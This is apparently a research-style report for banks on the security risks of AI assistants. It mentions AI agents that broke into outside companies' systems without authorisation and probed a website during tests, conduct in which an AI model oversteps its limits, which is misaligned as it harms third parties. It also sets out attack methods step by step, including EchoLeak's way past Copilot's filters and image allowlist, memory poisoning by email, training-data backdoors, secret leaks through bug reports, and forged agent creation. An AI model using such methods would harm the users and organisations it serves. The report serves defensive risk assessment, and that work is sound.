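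None of this shows that any model on the market has such a backdoor. The attacker has to control the training, and the proofs cover classifiers, not agents that write text and call tools. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theory to more complicated models, proving a white-box result for a large class of networks with many layers. The backdoored and honest networks are so close in total variation distance that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is much less than an attacker would need to make an agent pay a refund.

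*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison data cannot hide a backdoor this well. If a model can learn the secret rule for triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it too by repeating the training. Poisoning cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn. The proof assumes the defender has the full model and plenty of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A bank might have these after an attack, but not before it buys the system. Kaneko does not claim to show how to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

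### What detectors find and miss

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, is designed for a buyer who doesn't know the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat some of this material, then tests fragments of it as possible triggers. It looks for fragments that draw unusual attention inside the model and make its output unusually predictable. Inexact versions of a trigger often work, which makes the search easier.

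AI News reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, missing 12 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent by the rule for clean trials. In six more models, the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of these six.

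The scanner may also miss a backdoor whose examples the model barely memorised. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor of their own. Their method instead trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models' calculations differ. In one test, the backdoor's trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and prompts close to that subject also stood out. But Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included test prompts on subjects close to the triggers, and a bank could not be sure that its own prompts would include any.

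Pallakonda and colleagues tested methods that require different degrees of access. In one, a small, fast classifier picks out suspicious tool calls by the agent, and a language model assesses whether the user's request justifies them. This method caught every instance of their malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate calls, which would mean 173 false alarms a day for an assistant that makes 10,000 legitimate calls daily.

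| Method | What the defender needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 36 of 41 fixed-response backdoors | None on 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues: comparison with an imitation | Model files and a clean model | Ranks suspicious prompts | No rate per model |
| Pallakonda and colleagues: monitoring tool calls | The agent's tool calls | Every instance of one malicious call | 1.73% of legitimate calls |
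| Pallakonda and colleagues: sampling with more randomness | Model files and a way to recognise the malicious call | Call appeared on 2–4% of ordinary prompts at the highest setting | None in 12,000 trials on clean models |
| Pallakonda and colleagues: comparing weights | The original model and the publisher's training recipe | Both poisoned models tested had changed more than clean ones | Not measured |

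The sampling result depends on knowledge a bank would lack, because Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the malicious call by searching for its exact text.

### What a buyer can check

If a publisher has digitally signed a model file, a bank that downloads it can check the signature to confirm that nobody has changed the file since. This matters because other people often repackage popular models in compressed form, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that they could add a backdoor when they do so. But the check won't detect a backdoor that a dishonest publisher added before signing.

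Origin records list the original model, the training data and the people who later altered the model. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a bank with good records can check whether its AI assistant was trained on it. The records are only as reliable as the people who wrote them. The same is true of a supplier's statement that it has checked for backdoors, which is more useful if it includes the test method, the exact model version tested and the error rates.

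A bank that rents a model over the internet has no file to scan or verify. Only the developer can search the training data, and Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. The developer is also best placed to train a clean model in the same way for comparison. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer could one day prove mathematically that it followed an agreed training procedure. The proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself, and someone would have to guarantee that the random numbers were generated honestly. Banks usually pay for the developer's expertise in designing the procedure, which would make such a proof much harder to arrange.

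The bank can still control what the assistant does. Hu et al. and Pallakonda et al. both recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, which the bank can do without knowing the trigger or who planted it. The £50 cap limits a refund whether the cause is a backdoor or a fraudster's email. A clerk's approval helps only if the clerk sees every tool call, because the drafts from an agent like the one in *SilentCall* would look normal.

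## Counts from deployed systems: scans, flaw registers and surveys

In an experiment, the attackers already have access to the system. A bank also wants to know how many deployed systems attackers can reach, how often they attack and how often they succeed. Researchers have tried to find out by scanning the internet, searching web pages for planted instructions, consulting registers of known flaws and surveying firms. Each method misses a lot, and some also count harmless things.

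### Servers that answer strangers

Ollama is a free program for running language models on the user's own machine. It has no login, but by default it accepts requests only from that machine. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and many tutorials include that step.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned every IPv4 address (the internet's older numbering system) almost daily from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. They found Ollama at 152,137 addresses over the year, but at only about 13,250 on an average day. A quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day each. The daily number rose by 53 per cent, to 16,059.

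*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, reports a larger total of 175,108 hosts over 293 days. Of these hosts, 36 per cent appeared only once. SentinelLABS belongs to a company that sells security products. Both totals are more than ten times the number of servers an attacker could have reached on a typical day, and both can count one machine twice if its address changes.

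The daily figure is probably too low because Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's default port and did not scan IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed one exposed Ollama server on IPv6, but it covered routers and similar devices, where few people would run a model.

Many of the servers in these counts would be little use to an attacker. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) sampled 384 servers, of which 57 per cent produced text for a stranger. The most common model in early 2026 appeared on about 6,400 servers a day. It takes up only 271 megabytes and is hardly capable enough to run a bank's customer service. Some servers may be decoys that security researchers set up to watch attackers.

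An old version number is also weak evidence that a server is vulnerable. On the last day of the scan, about 9 per cent of the servers with a readable version number were running software older than the 2024 fix for a flaw that can let an attacker run programs on the machine. Xu and colleagues caution that whether an attacker can exploit the flaw depends on how the owner has configured the server. Their data are better evidence that owners neglect updates. For each of five security fixes, they tracked the addresses running software older than the fix. At most 2.9 per cent of each group had upgraded by the end of the study, and the rest had disappeared or were still out of date.

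SentinelLABS also found that 48 per cent of hosts advertise "tool calling", and considers exposed servers with this feature the most serious risk. But a server can advertise the feature without having any tools connected or any data to leak. Even then, strangers can use its computing power for free, delete its models or install their own.

### Servers that connect models to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard for connecting models to tools and data. An open MCP server is more worrying than an open model because its purpose is to give access to those tools and data.

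*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 7,973 working servers, of which 40.55 per cent let anyone use their tools without logging in. The researchers examined a random sample of these open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations that appeared to hold nothing sensitive, but one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The number of open servers is a poor measure of the potential damage if most of that damage would come from a few servers like this one.

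Padilla (2026, *Exposed by Design*) confirmed 640 MCP servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. Of those tested, 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, a standard method of logging in and granting access. This figure is not comparable with the 40.55 per cent, because it includes servers that lack OAuth but require a secret key and so are not open. About 70 per cent of Zhou and colleagues' servers lacked OAuth. The difference between the two OAuth figures may come from which servers each study could find and test.

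Padilla's tests found 68 flaws serious enough to report, so at most 16 per cent of the tested servers had such a flaw. These results are stronger evidence than version numbers because they come from testing the servers directly. However, 41.6 per cent of the servers confirmed in one round were gone three days later, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well 119 servers with OAuth had implemented it, and found at least one flaw in each. This does not show that every such server has a flaw, because they started with 2,428 servers and excluded many, including 316 that they could not test because of strict company access controls. The servers most like a bank's were therefore the least likely to be tested.

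Counts can also grow too quickly to interpret with confidence. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can act on its user's email and calendar. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 copies reachable from the internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier, though most still required an access token. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard, another security company, first found 24,034 copies and had found more than 40,000 by the end of its investigation. On 12 February, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported SecurityScorecard's new figure of more than 135,000, well above other counts published that day. OpenClaw was certainly spreading, but such a sudden jump probably also reflects a wider search.

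None of these scans shows how many of the systems belong to banks. An address often identifies only a cloud company, and SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the hosts it found. The scans would miss the bank's own assistant if the bank rents the model and keeps the assistant behind a firewall. An attacker can still reach the assistant without connecting to any of the bank's servers, because it reads email from strangers.

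### Instructions planted in web pages

Researchers can also count attacks already planted where AI systems might read them. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for well-known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

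The real injections included pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete the user's files. Google found little sophistication even in these, and thought many were experiments by individual website owners. It didn't find significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

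Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but did not give their number or their share of the total. The rise could have been from 25 cases to 33, or from 25,000 to 33,000.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses. The search found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Results from two commercial search engines for internet-connected devices brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

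| Purpose | Injections | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The malicious share depends on what counts as malicious. Khodayari and colleagues class all disruption as offensive, which puts the share above half. But website owners placed about four-fifths of the injections in the archive, and aimed many of them at programs that copy their pages. A bank would care more about the 13 attempts at theft and the 157 attempts to make a system run a destructive command or something similar. Together these make up about 1 per cent.

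Few of the injections would have worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing the injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8 per cent of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent.

Both searches looked for familiar phrases, so they probably missed the most capable attackers, who would avoid such phrases. The archive also leaves out pages behind a login, most social media and all private email. These figures therefore describe crude attacks on the public web, and a bank should not use them to estimate how many fraudsters will write to its assistant.

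Criminals appear to be taking more interest in indirect prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that they were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. That is evidence of intent, but not of how many agents the tools have compromised.

Attackers also plant malicious add-ons, or "skills", in the store that OpenClaw users download them from. Tenable, a security company, reports that an OpenClaw agent at another company, Koi, found a few hundred of them. The title of Koi's report, which the SANS Internet Storm Center links to, gives the number as 341. To estimate its risk from that count, a bank would need to know how many skills the store held and how often people installed the malicious ones.

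### Which flaws get into a register

The main public register of software flaws is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, on which MITRE bases its ranking. Software companies and other authorised bodies give each flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. An entry names the affected product and usually the affected versions, so a bank, for example, can compare the list with its own software and see what needs updating.

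Flaw registers work for the conventional software around a model. Xu and colleagues list 21 entries for Ollama, and Tenable mentions three for OpenClaw that involve running an attacker's commands. Registers work much less well for a model's behaviour. If an email fools a model 2 per cent of the time, every version may have the problem, and the developer may regard it as a known limitation of all language models. If the bank rents the model, it also has no fix to install, because the supplier makes any change on its own servers. Prompt injection is more likely to get an entry when a particular product makes it dangerous, for example by sending private data to any web address the model writes.

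The register also undercounts ordinary flaws. Zhou and colleagues found 325 flaws in their 119 servers and obtained nine CVE numbers, including one for the open customer database. One number can cover several flaws, and more numbers may follow, but someone who consulted only the register would see far fewer flaws than the study found. Delayed disclosure adds to the undercount. When Padilla's paper appeared, 49 of the 68 flaws were still secret to give the owners time to fix them.

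A product with more entries in a flaw register is not necessarily more dangerous. Popular products attract researchers, who find more flaws in them, while an obscure product with no entries may never have been properly examined.

Databases of AI incidents cover some of what the CVE list leaves out. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, whether or not any software was faulty, so it can include cases where someone tricked a chatbot into making a bad promise. But it also includes deepfakes and AI systems' own mistakes, so its total is not a count of attacks on AI systems. It also depends heavily on press coverage, so it is likely to miss attacks that victims don't disclose, such as a fraudulent refund whose cost a bank absorbs.

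### What firms and their supervisors know

Surveys can cover systems that scanners cannot detect. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published on 26 October, found that 86 per cent of the 196 firms that responded used AI, compared with 75 per cent in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, and that the results describe only the firms that took part. Most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms that completed the full survey. If firms that use AI were more likely to respond, the figures overstate its use across the sector.

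Among those 105 firms, 80 per cent had deployed agents. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of the survey, adds that most of these agents recommend actions for people to approve. Only 2 per cent of respondents had given agents broad autonomy, which would be about two firms. Even counting planned systems, fewer than 10 per cent expected to let agents make high-impact decisions such as initiating payments. So an assistant that pays refunds by itself would be unusual in British finance. A shortage of incidents involving such assistants may partly reflect how few there are.

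Percentages of firms can also mislead, because the ten largest users accounted for 43 per cent of all the AI systems reported. If one of them made its agents autonomous, the share of firms with autonomous agents would rise by about one percentage point, but the change might affect many more customers.

Supervisors in most countries have less information. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published its *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) in April, with help from the IMF and other organisations. According to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026), the report's survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and covered 350 financial firms, more than 140 AI suppliers, and 130 central banks and regulators. Only 24 per cent of the authorities collected data on how firms use AI, and 43 per cent had no plans to start within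 two years.

The survey also found that 76 per cent of financial institutions relied on OpenAI. A weakness in one supplier's models could therefore affect many institutions at once, a concern raised in the IMF note, and most supervisors would not have the data to identify the institutions affected.

### Why a low count is hard to interpret

The number of recorded attacks depends on how often attackers try, how often they succeed, and how many successes someone notices and reports. Suppose that 1,000 banks use assistants like the one in the running example, and that a register lists five successful attacks in a year. Very different situations could produce that number, as these invented figures show.

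| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Share recorded | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistants are hard to attack | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Few attackers are interested | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Banks rarely notice or report attacks | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

In the first situation, the banks could reasonably expand their use of the assistants. In the second, they are safe only until criminals take an interest. In the third, they are already losing money and probably recording the losses as ordinary refund fraud.

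For the public web up to early 2026, the existing counts best fit the second situation, because few injections aimed at theft and the attempts were crude. For private channels such as email, there is too little evidence to tell which situation applies. Poor detection is plausible there, because a successful attack leaves behind a normal-looking refund, and the best attacks in the 2026 competition also kept the agent from mentioning its actions.

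Other data could separate the three. To measure attackers' interest, a bank could set up decoy assistants that no customer has a reason to contact, and count the attacks on them. To measure detection, it could have testers send malicious emails without warning the security staff, and count how many the staff notice. It could also investigate a random sample of refunds, including those that raised no alarm.

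Two independent checks can be used to estimate how many attacks both missed. Suppose an audit finds 20 fraudulent refunds caused by injection, and monitoring software flagged ten, including two that the audit also found. The software caught a tenth of the audit's cases. If it catches a tenth of all cases, there were about 100 in total. The two checks found 28 different cases between them, so about 72 escaped both. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to catch the same obvious cases.

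The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that the FCA wants firms' incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-misses are useful because they reveal attempts that failed. But to interpret a change in the number of reports, the FCA would need to know how many assistants the firms run, how many messages they handle and how closely the firms monitor them. Otherwise, a rise could mean more attacks, more assistants or better monitoring.

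## Incidents and published demonstrations

A well-documented case can show how an attacker gets from an email to a customer's data, which a count of attacks can't. Published cases are either demonstrations or incidents. In a demonstration, researchers attack test accounts or a company's product and normally tell the company what they found. In an incident, someone uses an attack on people who haven't agreed to it. Press reports often call both hacks, so readers can easily overestimate the number of victims.

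### One email to Microsoft's assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, documents and other company data. In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee one email and steal data that Copilot had access to. The employee didn't have to click on anything, so specialists call the attack "zero-click".

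*EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, describes the attack step by step. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded so that Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed them. Copilot followed the instructions and put private data into a web address in its answer. Another safeguard was meant to catch links to outside sites, but Aim Labs wrote the link in a form it didn't recognise. The employee would still have had to click on the link, so Aim Labs made it the address of an image, which browsers load automatically. The browser could load images only from a list of approved sites, but one of the Microsoft sites on the list would pass the request on.

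Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix about four months later, in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the flaw was designated CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and that customers didn't need to do anything to get the fix.

Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The case study's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit only because Copilot was a product in use. Microsoft is in the best position to know whether there were victims, but its customers can't easily check, because a successful theft would have looked, from the employee's computer, like a browser loading a picture from a Microsoft address.

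Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in AI, but Willison (2025) called it an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that this kind of data theft requires: the system can read private data, it reads text from an attacker, and it has a way to send data out.

### Four studies in July 2026

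Four studies of the security of AI systems appeared within about ten days in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in the Next Web article *AI agent security*, wrote that four teams had broken AI agents in four ways and that "the flaw is the same one". If so, one remedy might address all four attacks.

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read web pages and act on them for the user. It has nine built-in tasks, including three that read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document. The user starts a task by clicking a button. The security company Manifold found that the extension never checks whether a person made the click, so another extension that can run code on Claude's website can fake the click and start a task. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed this by inspecting the extension's code.

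By default, Claude still asks the user for approval before it reads anything. Users can turn this off with a setting called "Act without asking", which raises Manifold's severity score from 7.7 to 9.6. The attacker can choose one of the nine tasks but can't write their own instructions, because Anthropic restricted outside requests to these tasks after an earlier flaw. The Hacker News doesn't explain how the attacker would get the contents of the emails from Claude, and it mentions no victims.

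Manifold reported the problem on 21 May and suggested a one-line fix. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. The 7 July version still contained the vulnerable code, and it remained unfixed a week later.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read their user's email and keep a memory. The attacker can send only one email and never sees how the agent responds. The attack succeeds only if the agent stores a false memory, gives the user no sign of this, and later behaves differently because of it. In 56 test cases, it succeeded 49 times against OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and 40 times against an agent that used Anthropic's software and Sonnet 4.6 model. It also remained effective against several kinds of defence.

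These rates are far higher than those in the 2026 competition. The models and tasks differed, but preparation probably explains part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues first trained a model to write the emails by practicing on an imitation agent, then sent the victim's agent only the finished emails.

All of this took place in test inboxes, so nobody was harmed. The researchers assume that users don't inspect the agent's memory. OpenClaw keeps its memory in readable text files, so an owner could find a false entry, but the files grow as the agent works and few people would keep checking them. Attackers can also use malicious links to poison an assistant's memory (Microsoft, 2026).

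In the third study, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that ten training examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a serious flaw that would let an attacker run commands on any computer that used the code. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

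Pallakonda and colleagues never got a backdoor to work with fewer than 750 examples, far more than the ten in Paxton-Fear's experiment. But their agents had to learn to behave normally until a certain date, and Digital Trends doesn't mention a trigger in Paxton-Fear's experiment. It is probably easier to train a model to misbehave than to train it to misbehave only under certain conditions.

Paxton-Fear's experiment had no victims, and neither did the research that Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) published for Microsoft in November. *Trained to betray* found that poisoned datasets and model files could make coding agents run an attacker's commands. But attackers have used a simpler route through the supply chain by putting malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's store, though Koi's count of these add-ons doesn't show whether anyone installed them.

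The remaining study involved no attack. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of suppliers' AI, tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Dropbox and Slack. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 37 per cent of them changed between mid-May and the end of June. For example, the number of tools in the Dropbox connector that could write data rose from three to ten. An organisation that approved a connector in May might have been using a more powerful one by July, and PromptArmor says suppliers rarely notify customers or ask for approval again.

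Many of these changes were small, such as a new description of an existing tool. The most worrying were to 21 connectors that could previously only read data and gained tools to create, edit or delete it. These were less than 1 per cent of the connectors in the study, which is much less alarming than a change every nine minutes.

### Do the four share a flaw?

Only two of the four studies attacked a complete agent. Paxton-Fear attacked a model, and PromptArmor measured changes that suppliers made openly. The four problems need different repairs, none of which would solve the other three. Anthropic's extension should check that a person made the click. An agent with a memory needs a rule about which text can enter that memory. The buyer of a downloaded model has to find out what data it was trained on, and an organisation that uses connectors has to review them after approving them.

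Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of Constantin's article, identifies access to personal data, memory and outside services as the common problem and connects it with the lethal trifecta. The trifecta describes EchoLeak exactly but fits the July studies less well, because a false memory can do harm without any data leaving the system, and a poisoned model that writes flawed code is dangerous even if it has no access to private files.

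The forged click doesn't depend on text from the attacker either. Manifold classifies it as indirect prompt injection, but the model receives only Anthropic's own instructions, and the flaw is the same whichever Claude model the user selects. It is an ordinary software error in a product that contains a model. Programmers have long known how to fix such errors, but not how to fix the weakness behind the memory attack.

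Constantin is right that each of these problems becomes more serious when the AI system has access to more data and tools. That is a good reason to limit access. But the same is true of almost any software flaw, so it doesn't show that the four problems have one cause or that one product could prevent them.

### Agents that read bug reports, and an agent made by a link

Some software projects use AI agents to handle bug reports and proposed code changes, which strangers can submit if the project is public. The agent can run commands, and the machine it runs on may hold passwords and other secrets.

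Elad Meged, who builds automated attack-testing tools at Novee Security, tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own projects. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes the basic attack. A bug report contains commands, and the agent runs them and posts the output in the discussion under the report. Anthropic's agent leaked secrets in this test.

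Meged says that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism". The software around the model approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. Each decision might have been reasonable by itself, and checking the steps separately would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic paid Meged for his findings and fixed the flaws, but he kept finding new ways to extract secrets. He says each fix showed him where to look next. In Google's agent, a restriction set by the project's owner didn't take effect when the agent ran a command, and the resulting advisory has the maximum severity score of 10. OpenAI's agent had a related weakness, where one stage of a job could leave files that the next stage treated as trustworthy. Meged prefers Google's response, an "Update to the Trust Model", because it treats the problem as one of design. He thinks paying for each bypass separately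 can make a problem look solved when it isn't.

Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes a flaw the company named AgentForger, which let an attacker create a new agent instead of deceiving an existing one. If an employee clicked on what looked like a normal ChatGPT link, OpenAI's software created an agent inside the employee's organisation. The agent had the employee's access and followed the attacker's instructions, with its approval steps switched off.

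OpenAI has fixed the flaw. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, emphasises in its announcement that every organisation using this feature of ChatGPT was exposed. If so, an attacker could have used the flaw against any of them, but this does not show how many, if any, were attacked.

### Instructions from a supplier

In some incidents, AI was the attacker. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* recounts how models from four developers got into outside companies' systems without authorisation during tests in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes agents from another evaluator's test probing Epoch's site. In a December 2026 case, AI agents were instead the target of instructions from one of China's largest technology companies.

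Customers of Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power and storage, can manage their accounts by typing commands into its official command-line tool, and some have an AI agent run the commands for them. One of these developers found that his agent's ordinary requests about servers, databases and billing returned a long block of English text instead of an answer. The text asked the agent for the user's login name and email address, the computer's internet address, and the agent's own task, instructions and tools. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) points out that a developer's cloud queries needed none of this information.

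The developer checked that the replies came from Alibaba's real servers. His evidence came from one computer, and another user couldn't reproduce the problem, but Alibaba then confirmed that it had sent the text. The company said that an agent's frequent requests had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would have used the details only for security. This doesn't explain why the developer could also get the text with a single request.

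The developer's agent sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent supplied the details. Alibaba hasn't said whether it received any. It has promised to stop returning such countermeasures as prompts, and to use countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of abuse.

Alibaba's motive resembles that of website owners who plant text to disrupt programs that copy their pages. But Alibaba sent its text to customers' agents through an official channel, and those agents could read files on the customers' computers. A rule telling a bank's assistant to be suspicious of emails from strangers but trust replies from the bank's suppliers would have let Alibaba's instructions through. The connection had a valid security certificate, which proves who sent a message but doesn't show that an agent can safely follow it.

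Suppliers also put instructions into agents' input as a normal part of their products. By the end of June, 283 of the connectors in PromptArmor's study had begun doing this. One includes an instruction to send the supplier feedback whenever a tool gives bad results, and PromptArmor warns that the feedback could include sensitive data the user was working on. A bank's customer data could leak this way without anyone intending harm.

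### Why cases don't give a rate

A published demonstration proves that an attack worked on at least one version of a product, and shows how. A bank can use it to check whether its own assistant is open to the same attack. But the bank can't use such demonstrations to estimate how often attackers succeed, because researchers tend to choose well-known products, keep trying until something works and publish little about their failures.

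Severity scores come from a standard scale that mainly reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do. They don't measure how often attackers use it. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10, but according to Microsoft it was not used in any real attacks.

None of these demonstrations took place at a bank, insurer, hospital or public body, so they can't show whether attackers have succeeded against such organisations. This is little reassurance, because these organisations buy from the same suppliers. Most financial institutions in the Cambridge survey relied on OpenAI, though not necessarily on the feature with the AgentForger flaw.

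### Whose access the attacker borrows

The cases that involve agents or assistants have more in common in their permissions than in their flaws:

| Case | What the AI system could reach | Way in | Known victims | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An employee's emails and files | An email | None, according to Microsoft | Fixed in May 2025 |
| Claude for Chrome | The user's email, documents and calendar | A faked click | None reported | No fix by 14 July 2026 |
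| Zhang and colleagues | Email and the agent's memory | An email | None; test inboxes | Attack still worked against several defences |
| Anthropic's coding agent | Commands and a project's secrets | A bug report | None reported; demonstration | Repeated fixes |
| AgentForger | Whatever the employee could reach | A link | None reported; demonstration | Fixed |
| Alibaba Cloud | The developer's computer and cloud account | A supplier's error message | No agent known to have complied | Promise to stop |

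Each case is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the AI system had access that the attacker, or in the last case the supplier, lacked.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) finds the same pattern in browsers with built-in agents. People use the same browser for banking, health records and social media, and an agent built into it can reach all of them. Browser makers and website developers spent years preventing one website from misusing a visitor's login at another. An agent that works across all these sites can undo that protection unless its developer isolates it from some of them.

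Approval steps helped in some of these cases. Claude for Chrome shows an approval box before the faked click can reach the user's email, unless the user has turned it off. AgentForger was more dangerous because the new agent had no such step. But the checks in Anthropic's coding agent approved the harmful commands, and in EchoLeak the browser loaded the image automatically, so the employee had nothing to approve.

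Similarly, a clerk who approves every refund would not see account data leaving the bank in a request for a picture. To prevent such a leak, the bank has to limit which web addresses the assistant and the clerk's browser can contact while they handle customers' data. It also has to check that no permitted site will forward requests elsewhere, because EchoLeak used a site that did so to get past the browser's list of permitted sites.

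## How to assess one system before it goes live

A list of permitted web addresses is one of several limits that a bank can build before its assistant handles real customers' data. The bank can work out which limits it needs, and how much risk they leave, in six steps:

1. List what the assistant reads, who can write that material, what data it holds and what it can do.
2. Assume that the model obeys an attacker, and write down the worst result.
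3. Limit that result with ordinary code.
4. Test what remains with people who adapt their attacks, under a fixed budget and a stopping rule.
5. State the residual risk as a range, with the assumptions behind it.
6. Log inputs and actions, and test again when the model, a tool or a data source changes.

The first three steps don't require the bank to know how often attacks succeed, which helps, because the published rates vary so much.

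### What the assistant could do for an attacker

The inventory should record who can write each piece of text, including text in the bank's own databases.

| What the assistant reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone with an email account |
| Account records | Staff, and outsiders through payment references and complaint forms |
| The refund policy | Staff with editing rights |
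| Its own memory | The assistant, after reading any of the above |
| Replies from suppliers' tools | The supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems |

The assistant holds names, addresses and balances. It can search accounts, draft replies, save notes and pay refunds.

The European standards body ETSI requires an inventory of this kind, including the connections between systems. In *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), ETSI also tells developers to manage the risk from functions a system doesn't need. If the bank's model can read pictures but the job involves only text, the bank should switch off picture reading. *AI Insights* describes attackers hiding instructions in images attached to emails, hoping that the software handling images is less well defended.

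In the second step, the bank assumes, as David C does, that the attacker has direct access to the tools. An assistant that obeyed the attacker could pay refunds to a fraudster's accounts, send one customer's records to another person, give false advice, or save a false note that affects later replies. Staff should keep a result on the list even if the model refused to produce it in a demonstration, because the list has to stay correct if the model's resistance fails.

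### A loss limit that doesn't depend on the model

If the payment software rejects any refund above £50 and stops after 200 refunds in a day, direct losses from refunds cannot exceed £10,000 a day (200 × £50), whatever the attack success rate. If a fraudster sends 1,000 emails in a day, the bank loses about £250 if 0.5 per cent of them work and £10,000 if they all do.

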